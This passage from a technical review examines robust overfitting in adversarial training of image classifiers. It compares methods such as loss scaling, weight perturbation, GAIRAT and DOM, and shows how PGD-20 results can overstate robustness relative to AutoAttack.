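| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary adversarial training | 28.01 | 20.39 | 23.61 | 18.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | Loss scaling | 20.09 | 18.14 | 13.41 | 11.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | Weight perturbation | 31.27 | 30.57 | 25.66 | 25.28 |

On CIFAR-10, loss scaling appears to prevent overfitting under PGD-20, but it leaves the network much less robust to AutoAttack than ordinary training does. Under PGD-20, accuracy falls only 0.03 points from the best checkpoint to the last, and it peaks higher than with ordinary training. Under AutoAttack, accuracy is roughly half as high, and the loss-scaled network at its best is about 14 points below the ordinary network after it has overfitted.

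The discrepancy is even larger with Wide ResNet-34-10 on SVHN, where loss scaling scored 78.96% under PGD-20 and 34.66% under AutoAttack.

A network can therefore have a narrow gap and still perform poorly. The gap measures how much robust accuracy changes, so a network that gave the same answer to every CIFAR-10 image would score 10% throughout and have a gap of zero. Wu and colleagues found something similar for the gap between training and test accuracy. Of the methods they compared, early stopping had the smallest gap but not the highest robust test accuracy, because it ended training when the network could resist attacks on only about 60% of the training images.

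Yu and colleagues attribute the AutoAttack result to a known weakness of loss scaling. They say it makes the network sensitive to attacks that multiply the logits by a constant while searching for a perturbation. They add that this does not matter for their purpose, because they designed loss scaling to verify the cause of robust overfitting, not as a defence. But if PGD-20 overstates robustness so badly, it may also miss part of any decline, so a flat PGD-20 curve is poor evidence about the cause. The AutoAttack gap of 1.19 points is better evidence, although the network had much less robustness to lose.

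A simplified problem helps show how loss scaling could mislead PGD. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) considers training that changes the logits of a single image directly, with nothing opposing the changes. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. With K classes and a constant weight of 1 on the cross-entropy loss, this margin eventually grows like ln(Kt), where t is training time. For ten classes, it rises from about 6.9 at t = 100 to 9.2 at t = 1,000.

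Under loss scaling, the gradient does not shrink as the margin grows. In the same problem, the margin would increase by about ℓ_min × K/(K − 1), or 1.67, per unit of time, adding 1,500 over the same period. In real training, factors such as the penalty on large weights and the attack itself oppose this growth. But loss scaling clearly rewards very large logits, and Croce and Hein showed that these can shrink PGD's gradient to zero.

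On CIFAR-100, loss scaling makes the network less robust even under PGD-20. The threshold of 4.0 may be the cause, because the gradient on a well-fitted image can approach 4, while the gradient on an image whose loss is above the threshold cannot exceed 1. The result was much the same with Wide ResNet-34-10, where loss scaling reached 14.61% under AutoAttack, compared with 26.98% for ordinary training and 29.49% for weight perturbation.

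Weight perturbation improves robustness under both attacks, so its narrow gap is not due to a weak test. Its accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images is 84.77% at the end of training, almost the same as the 84.72% for ordinary training. Loss scaling lowers this accuracy to 79.48%.

Hameed and Buesser got similar results when they reran the weight-perturbing version on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy fell from a best of 50.43% to 49.96% at the end of training. On SVHN, it fell from 51.60% to 49.20%, while with ordinary training it fell from 45.59% to 39.97%.

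### How much comes from choosing small-loss examples

AWP raises the loss on the whole batch, so comparing it with MLCAT shows what singling out small-loss examples adds. MLCAT's best checkpoint is 2.94 points ahead of AWP under PGD-20, but only 0.76 points ahead under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack lead is probably real, since the standard deviations over repeated runs are about 0.1, but AWP alone provides 1.95 of the 2.71 points that MLCAT gains over ordinary training under that attack.

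Robust weight perturbation follows the same pattern. With Wide ResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, it beat AWP by 4.30 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.84 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which targets the difference between logits instead of the cross-entropy. The three-point lead on the smaller network was also measured under PGD-20, so it may overstate the benefit of the threshold. On CIFAR-100, robust weight perturbation beat AWP by only 0.28 points, even under PGD-20.

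Hameed and Buesser's loss distributions show that MLCAT fit the training images less closely than ordinary training did, with roughly half as many images having losses below 0.5. Temporal ensembling, which Dong and colleagues designed to stop the network from memorising hard images, produced a number between the two. When Hameed and Buesser added the natural loss to either method, the share of images with very small losses rose and robust accuracy fell.

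They also combined the two methods, expecting that treating both large-loss and small-loss examples might work better than treating either alone. The combination reached 50.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, barely more than the 50.43% for MLCAT alone, and its training curves closely resembled MLCAT's. We would expect this if both methods mainly keep the model from confidently fitting the same images.

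SVHN was an exception. Temporal ensembling did not prevent overfitting there because it started near the first learning-rate cut, after the network had already fitted the training images with high confidence. MLCAT has no fixed starting time and acts as soon as losses fall below the threshold.

### Lowering the small losses

If raising small losses prevents overfitting, lowering them might make it worse. Yu and colleagues tested this in two ways. They divided each small loss by the coefficient ℓ_min/ℓ in one run and subtracted the weight perturbation instead of adding it in another. Robust overfitting remained in both runs, and the network became less robust. They take this as support for raising the losses.

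The loss-scaling half of the test is harder to interpret than it looks. Dividing by the coefficient shrinks the gradient from 0.05 to about 0.002 for an image with p = 0.95, and from 0.75 to 0.69 for one with p = 0.25. This gives small-loss examples less influence, which is a milder version of data ablation, yet complete removal eliminates overfitting.

The difference is probably that removal stops lowering an example's loss at 1.5, while reducing the example's influence in proportion to its loss slows the fit but still moves the loss towards zero. The number of updates or their total size therefore matters less than whether training keeps lowering the loss.

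### Editing the photographs

Yu and colleagues' follow-up also raises small losses by changing the images. It edits them with AugMix to limit the share of each batch with losses below the threshold.

Tightening the limit narrowed the best-last gap but widened the difference between PGD-20 and AutoAttack accuracy. At the best checkpoint, PGD-20 accuracy was 4.40 points higher than AutoAttack accuracy with a limit of 1.0, and 10.81 points higher with a limit of 0.2. Yu and colleagues say that this augmentation weakens the defence against strong attacks.

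Unlike a stronger training attack, the edits did not lower accuracy on unperturbed images. With a limit of 0.6, that accuracy was 85.45% at the end of training, compared with 84.11% for ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy against AutoAttack improved by 0.39 points at the best checkpoint and 2.43 points at the last.

Achieving these gains takes about eight times as long as ordinary adversarial training. The 2024 version reports 1,222.9 seconds per epoch on one graphics card, so a 200-epoch run takes 68 hours. Because AugMix chooses its edits at random, the trainer may need many attempts before enough losses rise above the threshold. With AWP or MLCAT as the base method, fewer images need editing and an epoch takes 220 to 354 seconds, but the gains are smaller. For MLCAT, the best AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.54% to 50.61%, which is within the variation between runs.

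Three other augmentation methods also reduced overfitting, though robust accuracy fluctuated considerably during training. A useful control would be to edit the same number of randomly chosen images, because the benefit could come from training the network on more varied images, whatever their losses.

### Giving small-loss examples less weight

Another method, GAIRAT, starts from a similar diagnosis and does the reverse of loss scaling. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, count how many PGD steps an image survives before the network misclassifies it. An image that survives many steps is "guarded", and one that fails quickly is "attackable". The count κ, out of a maximum of K steps, determines how much the image's loss matters:

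$$\omega = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

With λ = 0 and ten steps, an image that fails at once has a weight of almost 1, one that survives five steps has 0.5, and one that survives all ten has about 0.00005. The trainer then divides each weight by the total for the batch. If three images in a batch of five survive every step and the other two fail at once, those two each get about half of the total weight in the loss.

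Images that the model classifies correctly throughout the attack usually have small losses, so GAIRAT comes close to removing many small-loss examples. Unlike data ablation, it also increases the weight of the remaining images, so the update doesn't shrink.

Zhang and colleagues report that the number of guarded images rises sharply when the learning rate drops. They argue that these images dominate training and reinforce what the network has already learned, so the attackable images have little influence. GAIRAT weights all images equally for the first 30 of 100 epochs and introduces unequal weights at the first learning-rate cut.

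Whether this reduces robust overfitting depends on the attack. The results below are for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. PGD+ runs 40 steps from each of five random starts.

| Training | PGD-20, best (%) | PGD-20, last (%) | PGD-20 gap (points) | PGD+, best (%) | PGD+, last (%) | PGD+ gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.96 | 46.73 | 5.23 | 51.28 | 46.08 | 5.20 |
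| GAIRAT | 57.81 | 53.76 | 4.05 | 55.61 | 50.32 | 5.29 |

The gap is about a point narrower under PGD-20 and no narrower under PGD+. This helps explain why Ge and colleagues list GAIRAT among the methods that worsen robust overfitting.

GAIRAT's higher accuracy disappears under a better attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits by a constant α while PGD searched for a perturbation. With α = 10, the accuracy of a GAIRAT network fell from 53.76% to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack on an ordinary adversarially trained network, whose accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. When each network faces the attack that damages it more, GAIRAT's accuracy is almost three points lower. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GAIRAT does not defend equally well against all attacks.

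Scaling the logits helps because of how PGD combines the wrong classes. The gradient that it follows is:

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Each wrong class k contributes its own direction to the gradient, weighted by its probability p_k. Suppose the true class has a logit of 1.0, its closest rival 0.8 and the other eight classes 0. The rival then receives only 22% of the total weight on wrong classes, so PGD moves the image mostly towards classes the model is unlikely to predict. With α = 10, the rival receives 99.7%, so PGD moves the image almost entirely towards the most likely wrong class.

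Kanai and colleagues found such small margins in networks trained with GAIRAT and similar reweighting methods. In ordinary adversarial training, the margins of CIFAR-10 training images form two groups, one near zero for hard images and one much larger for easy images. With the reweighting methods, the margins form a single sharp peak near zero. These methods lowered the margins of the easy images, making them easier to attack, and did not raise the margins of the hard ones.

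GAIRAT and loss scaling may therefore make PGD less effective for opposite reasons, with the logits too close together in GAIRAT and too far apart in loss scaling. Testing the loss-scaled networks with different values of α would show whether this is right, but Yu and colleagues did not do so.

Kanai and colleagues' own remedy is to leave easy images alone and use a different loss on those with small margins:

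$$\ell_{\text{OVR}} = -z_y + \sum_{k} \ln\big(1 + e^{z_k}\big)$$

In their simplified problem, this loss eventually produces margins twice as large as cross-entropy does, whatever constant weight the cross-entropy has. It also improved accuracy under AutoAttack in their experiments. Some ways of emphasising hard images are therefore not harmful, so the hard images themselves may not explain GAIRAT's weakness.

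In the 2023 version of their follow-up, Yu and colleagues say that GAIRAT and MLCAT have completely opposite aims, yet both reduce robust overfitting. They explain that GAIRAT reduces the influence of features that fail on new images, while MLCAT prevents the network from forming them. This explanation reconciles the two results, but it allows either more or less weight to succeed, so it can't be used to predict which way to adjust the weight.

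A looser fit explains GAIRAT, data ablation and weight perturbation more simply, since each reduces the pressure to lower losses that are already small. It does not explain loss scaling, which increases that pressure, unless overshooting keeps the losses up. Logging the training losses under loss scaling would show whether they stay up. If most of them stayed near the threshold, overshooting would be the likely reason for the narrow gap. If they fell close to zero, the network would have fitted its training images very closely without much further decline in robust test accuracy, so close fitting alone could not cause robust overfitting.

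## Does loss on the clean image find the same examples?

Yu and colleagues sort training examples by adversarial loss, which requires attacking each image first. *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2023) sorts them by natural loss, the loss on the clean image, so it can apply the same removal test with or without an attack. The paper runs the test on ordinary training, PGD training, and adversarial training with a single-step attack.

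Nearly the same images rank as easiest under natural loss and adversarial loss. But a threshold of 1.5 removes many more images when applied to natural loss. On CIFAR-10, this removal reduces robust overfitting measured with PGD-20 but worsens it measured with AutoAttack.

### Removing confident examples from ordinary training

Lin and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs without attacks, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 150 and 225. Shortly after the first cut, accuracy on training images was about 5 points higher than on test images. The share of training images with a loss below 0.2 also jumped by 20%. A loss below 0.2 means that the network gives the true class a probability above 0.82, so they call these images "high-confidence". They then removed different groups of them after the first cut:

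| High-confidence examples removed | Test error (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.84 | – |
| All | 4.63 | −0.21 |
| Only the original ones | 5.57 | +0.73 |
| Only the transformed ones | 4.42 | −0.42 |

Lin and colleagues call these numbers a "generalization gap", but the first two are the final test errors in their main results. Test error and the generalization gap are almost equal when a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly.

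The improvement from removing all the high-confidence examples amounts to 21 of the 10,000 test images, which could be due to chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan found that this variation is close to what one would expect if the network made independent errors on different test images:

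$$\text{standard deviation} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i\,(1-\varepsilon_i)}$$

Here n is the number of test images and ε_i is the share of runs that misclassify image i. The formula predicts 0.145 points. A lucky run therefore gets more of these test images right but is hardly any better on new ones.

If Lin and colleagues' runs vary as much as Jordan's, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard deviation of about 0.12 points. A difference of 0.21 points would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The harm from removing the original examples is much too large for chance to be a likely explanation. The benefit from removing the transformed ones is 3.4 standard deviations if 4.42% is also an average of three runs, or 2.4 if it is from a single run.

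Removing all high-confidence examples also lowered the final test error in eight other comparisons, covering other datasets, a larger network, a vision transformer and a gradual learning-rate schedule. If removal had no effect, the error would be lower in all nine comparisons only about once in 500 times. The benefit is therefore probably real but small, and choosing the threshold by test error may have exaggerated it slightly.

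The effects of removing the two groups aren't additive. If they were, removing both would give an error of 4.84 + 0.73 − 0.42 = 5.15%, rather than 4.63%. One possible reason is that removing only the original examples leaves the network free to fit the harder images very closely, with fewer typical images to balance them, while removing both groups limits how closely it fits any image.

### Over-memorization

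Lin and colleagues also removed high-confidence examples from training and tracked their losses afterwards. The loss on the transformed examples rose by only about 0.01, much less than on the originals. A rise from 0.05 to 0.06, for instance, lowers the probability of the true class from 0.951 to 0.942.

They call this behaviour "over-memorization". The network suddenly becomes confident about certain training examples and stays confident after it stops training on them, and it performs worse on new images.

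Memorisation in Feldman's sense depends on how a network would do on an image if it had never trained on it. Persistence is different, because the network here had already trained on every image for 150 epochs. Its weights might still store something specific to a removed image, or the remaining images might be enough for it to recognise that image. In the second case, the network would not have memorised the image.

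Training new networks from scratch without the transformed examples would distinguish between these explanations. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on the hardest images in adversarial training and found strong signs of memorisation. However, they did not select images by when their losses fell.

The smaller learning rate after the cut probably slows forgetting too. This could help explain why the transformed examples' loss rose so little, but not why the original examples' loss rose more in the same run.

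### How well the two losses agree

PGD training uses only perturbed images. Lin and colleagues nevertheless found that the number of training images with small losses rose sharply when robust overfitting began, whether the loss was measured on the perturbed or the unperturbed images.

They ranked the training images by natural loss and by adversarial loss, then divided each ranking into ten equal groups. The two lowest-loss groups shared about 4,500 of their 5,000 images, or 90%. If the rankings were unrelated, they would share about 500. TRADES training gave a similar result.

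Some agreement is unavoidable, because the worst-case adversarial loss can't be lower than the natural loss. An image with an adversarial loss near zero must also have a natural loss near zero. The reverse is not true, as these two invented images show:

| Image | Natural loss | Adversarial loss | Natural loss below 1.5? | Adversarial loss below 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical frog | 0.05 | 0.11 | yes | yes |
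| Frog half hidden by leaves | 0.51 | 3.00 | yes | no |

The network classifies the clean image of the half-hidden frog correctly but misclassifies it under attack. With a threshold on natural loss, the image counts as already learned, even though the network is still not robust to attacks on it.

The 90% overlap is weak evidence about a threshold of 1.5, because it describes the easiest tenth of the images and the threshold falls much further up the ranking. Lin and colleagues also split the images at a natural loss of 1.5 and found that the two groups had clearly different average adversarial losses. But we can't tell from the averages how many images resemble the half-hidden frog.

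### The two versions of DOM

Lin and colleagues' method, Distraction Over-Memorization (DOM), has a removal version and an augmentation version. The removal version trains on perturbed images but uses the natural loss to choose them:

$$L = \sum_{i} \mathbb{1}\big[\ell(f_w(x_i), y_i) > T\big]\; \ell\big(f_w(x_i'), y_i\big)$$

A removed image returns to training if its natural loss rises above the threshold T. Lin and colleagues expect this to happen to normally learned images but rarely to over-memorized ones, so they remove all small-loss images without trying to separate the two kinds.

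The augmentation version keeps these images and edits them with AugMix or RandAugment, which both make random changes. It tries up to a fixed number of edits, two to five in most settings, to find one that raises the natural loss above T. The trainer then attacks the edited image as usual.

Both versions start halfway through training, which is also the first learning-rate cut in ordinary and PGD training. The thresholds vary widely:

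| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| PGD | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| Single-step | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 |

For PGD training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these thresholds are the same as those Yu and colleagues used for adversarial loss. The CIFAR-100 threshold for single-step training is almost exactly 4.61, the loss from guessing uniformly among 100 classes, so it removes nearly every image whose clean loss is lower than that of guessing.

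The accuracy of Lin and colleagues' ordinary PGD-trained network roughly indicates how many more images a threshold on natural loss removes than one on adversarial loss. At its best checkpoint on CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 81.70% of unperturbed test images and 52.33% under PGD-20. This checkpoint usually comes soon after the first learning-rate cut, before training and test performance diverge much. Most correctly classified images have losses below 1.5, and so do some misclassified ones.

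A natural-loss threshold of 1.5 would therefore remove roughly 40,000 to 45,000 of the 50,000 training images at that point, compared with about 30,000 for the same threshold on adversarial loss. The network misclassifies most of the remaining 5,000 to 10,000 images even without an attack.

The relative difference could grow later. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* reports that an 18-layer network trained on all of CIFAR-100 correctly classified over 99% of unperturbed training images and 85% of attacked ones. If every correctly classified image were removed, fewer than 500 images would remain under the natural criterion and about 7,500 under the adversarial one. Removing images would itself keep more losses high, so these numbers show the direction of the difference but not the actual size of Lin and colleagues' training set.

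### PGD and AutoAttack disagree

The table shows the robust accuracy of 18-layer networks after PGD training, averaged over three runs:

| Dataset | Training | PGD-20, best → last (%) | PGD-20 gap (points) | AutoAttack, best → last (%) | AutoAttack gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary adversarial training | 52.33 → 45.16 | 7.17 | 48.02 → 42.70 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | DOM, removal | 55.48 → 52.52 | 2.96 | 42.87 → 32.90 | 9.97 |
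| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary adversarial training | 29.32 → 21.92 | 7.40 | 25.19 → 19.81 | 5.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | DOM, removal | 29.45 → 25.14 | 4.31 | 20.41 → 17.59 | 2.82 |
| SVHN | Ordinary adversarial training | 53.50 → 48.32 | 5.18 | 45.45 → 38.51 | 6.94 |
| SVHN | DOM, removal | 54.31 → 49.59 | 4.72 | 41.74 → 31.22 | 10.52 |

On CIFAR-10, removing the examples nearly doubles the fall in accuracy under AutoAttack, and the final network is almost ten points less robust than the one trained on all the data. The standard deviations of these final accuracies are only about one point, so chance can't explain the difference. Under PGD-20 alone, removal appears to prevent more than half of the fall and produce a more robust network.

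Removing the examples narrows the AutoAttack gap on CIFAR-100, but only because peak accuracy is much lower. The best checkpoint reaches 20.41%, barely better than the ordinary network after it has overfitted.

PGD-20 also becomes more misleading as removal continues. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-20 exceeds accuracy under AutoAttack by 12.61 points at the best checkpoint and 19.62 at the last. The difference is 2.46 points for the ordinary network at the end of training.

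Lin and colleagues suggest that removal discards useful information. The results also resemble those of GAIRAT and a similar reweighting method, MAIL. On CIFAR-10, Kanai and colleagues measured AutoAttack accuracies of 37.7% for GAIRAT, 39.6% for MAIL and 48.0% for ordinary adversarial training.

*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) suggests that such methods do poorly against strong attacks because they greatly reduce the influence of less vulnerable images. The version of DOM that removes examples gives most of those images no weight, so it could have the same weakness. One test would be to check whether networks trained with it have small margins on easy images, as GAIRAT's do.

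Keeping the images avoids most of the damage. AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 48.39% to 44.27% with RandAugment applied in the usual way, but only from 48.41% to 46.62% with DOM's version, which edits small-loss images repeatedly. When Hameed and Buesser tested the weight-perturbing version of MLCAT, its AutoAttack accuracy fell by less than half a point.

Removing examples by natural loss leaves about three points of overfitting on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 and makes overfitting worse under AutoAttack, so these results do not support the claim that removal eliminates robust overfitting. They do not directly refute Yu and colleagues' data ablation, which removes fewer images and starts at the beginning of training. But they make it more likely that AutoAttack would show a fall in accuracy where that experiment's curves are flat.

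The small-loss examples could still contribute to overfitting. Removing them might prevent that harm but cause another by leaving the network with too little training on easy images.

### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

When Lin and colleagues varied the threshold in ordinary training, a low threshold missed too many over-memorized examples, and a high one removed so much data that the network underfitted.

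In adversarial training, higher thresholds generally gave better PGD accuracy, with no similar trade-off. However, Lin and colleagues warn that raising the threshold can make the network more vulnerable to AutoAttack. Tuning the threshold with PGD would therefore tend to remove too much.

They also tried an adaptive threshold, which depends on the losses in the current batch, with the same 40% setting throughout. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, it lowered the final test error from 4.84% to 4.68%, a smaller improvement than the fixed threshold gave.

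With the adaptive threshold, the best-last gap for PGD training was 6.26 points under PGD-20, compared with 7.17 without removal and 2.96 with the fixed threshold of 1.5, so most of the overfitting remained. The large improvement under PGD-20 seems to depend on the fixed threshold, perhaps because it removes so many images. Lin and colleagues report no AutoAttack results for the adaptive threshold, so it is unclear whether gentler removal avoids the damage.

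### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training saves computation by replacing the repeated steps of PGD with one. The version that Lin and colleagues used starts from a random point within the budget:

$$x' = \Pi\Big(x + \eta + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_w(x+\eta), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here η is the random starting perturbation and α is the step size. In catastrophic overfitting, the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks during this kind of training but still resists the single-step attack.

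In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) found that accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. A more detailed recording showed PGD accuracy falling from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the single-step attack and PGD directions dropped from 0.82 to 0, so the training attack no longer pointed towards the perturbations that fooled the network. A three-step attack was also misleading, as accuracy under it rose to 86%.

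Robust overfitting is more gradual than catastrophic overfitting and can occur without it. When Rice and colleagues reduced the single-step attack's step size to 7/255, they avoided catastrophic overfitting, but error under PGD still rose from 53.7% to 59.8% late in training.

The two kinds of overfitting may still have something in common. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that class attribution similarity, its measure of features shared between classes, fell to 2.1 after a catastrophic collapse. Lin and colleagues propose over-memorization as another common factor, because the number of small-loss examples jumps at the start of both.

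Their treatments gave these final accuracies in single-step training:

| Treatment of small-loss images | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 (%) | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 (%) | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Removal | 47.09 | 17.10 | 12.68 | 7.65 |
| Repeated AugMix | 45.15 | 41.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Repeated RandAugment | 50.10 | 42.53 | 27.44 | 21.38 |

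Removal prevents a complete collapse, but robustness is again much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. Accuracy on clean images also drops, from 87.77% to 71.66% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.28% to 26.39% on CIFAR-100.

Repeated RandAugment works much better. Using RandAugment in the usual way left robust accuracy at zero on both datasets, so more varied images alone don't explain the improvement. Raising the losses of selected images seems to matter, although repeatedly editing the same number of random images would be a better control.

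The collapse may partly cause the jump in small-loss examples. Once the single-step attack stops working, the network is effectively training on unperturbed images, which are easier to fit. Removing the small-loss images shows that continued training on them contributes to the collapse, but it doesn't show that the network must memorise them before it collapses.

Other methods prevent the collapse without selecting images. *SORA* (2026) describes several that change the attack, such as adding random noise or adjusting its step size. Pan instead keeps a running average of the weights and resets the network to it when robustness on held-out images drops. Combined with extra terms in the training objective, this prevented collapse in every run and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.
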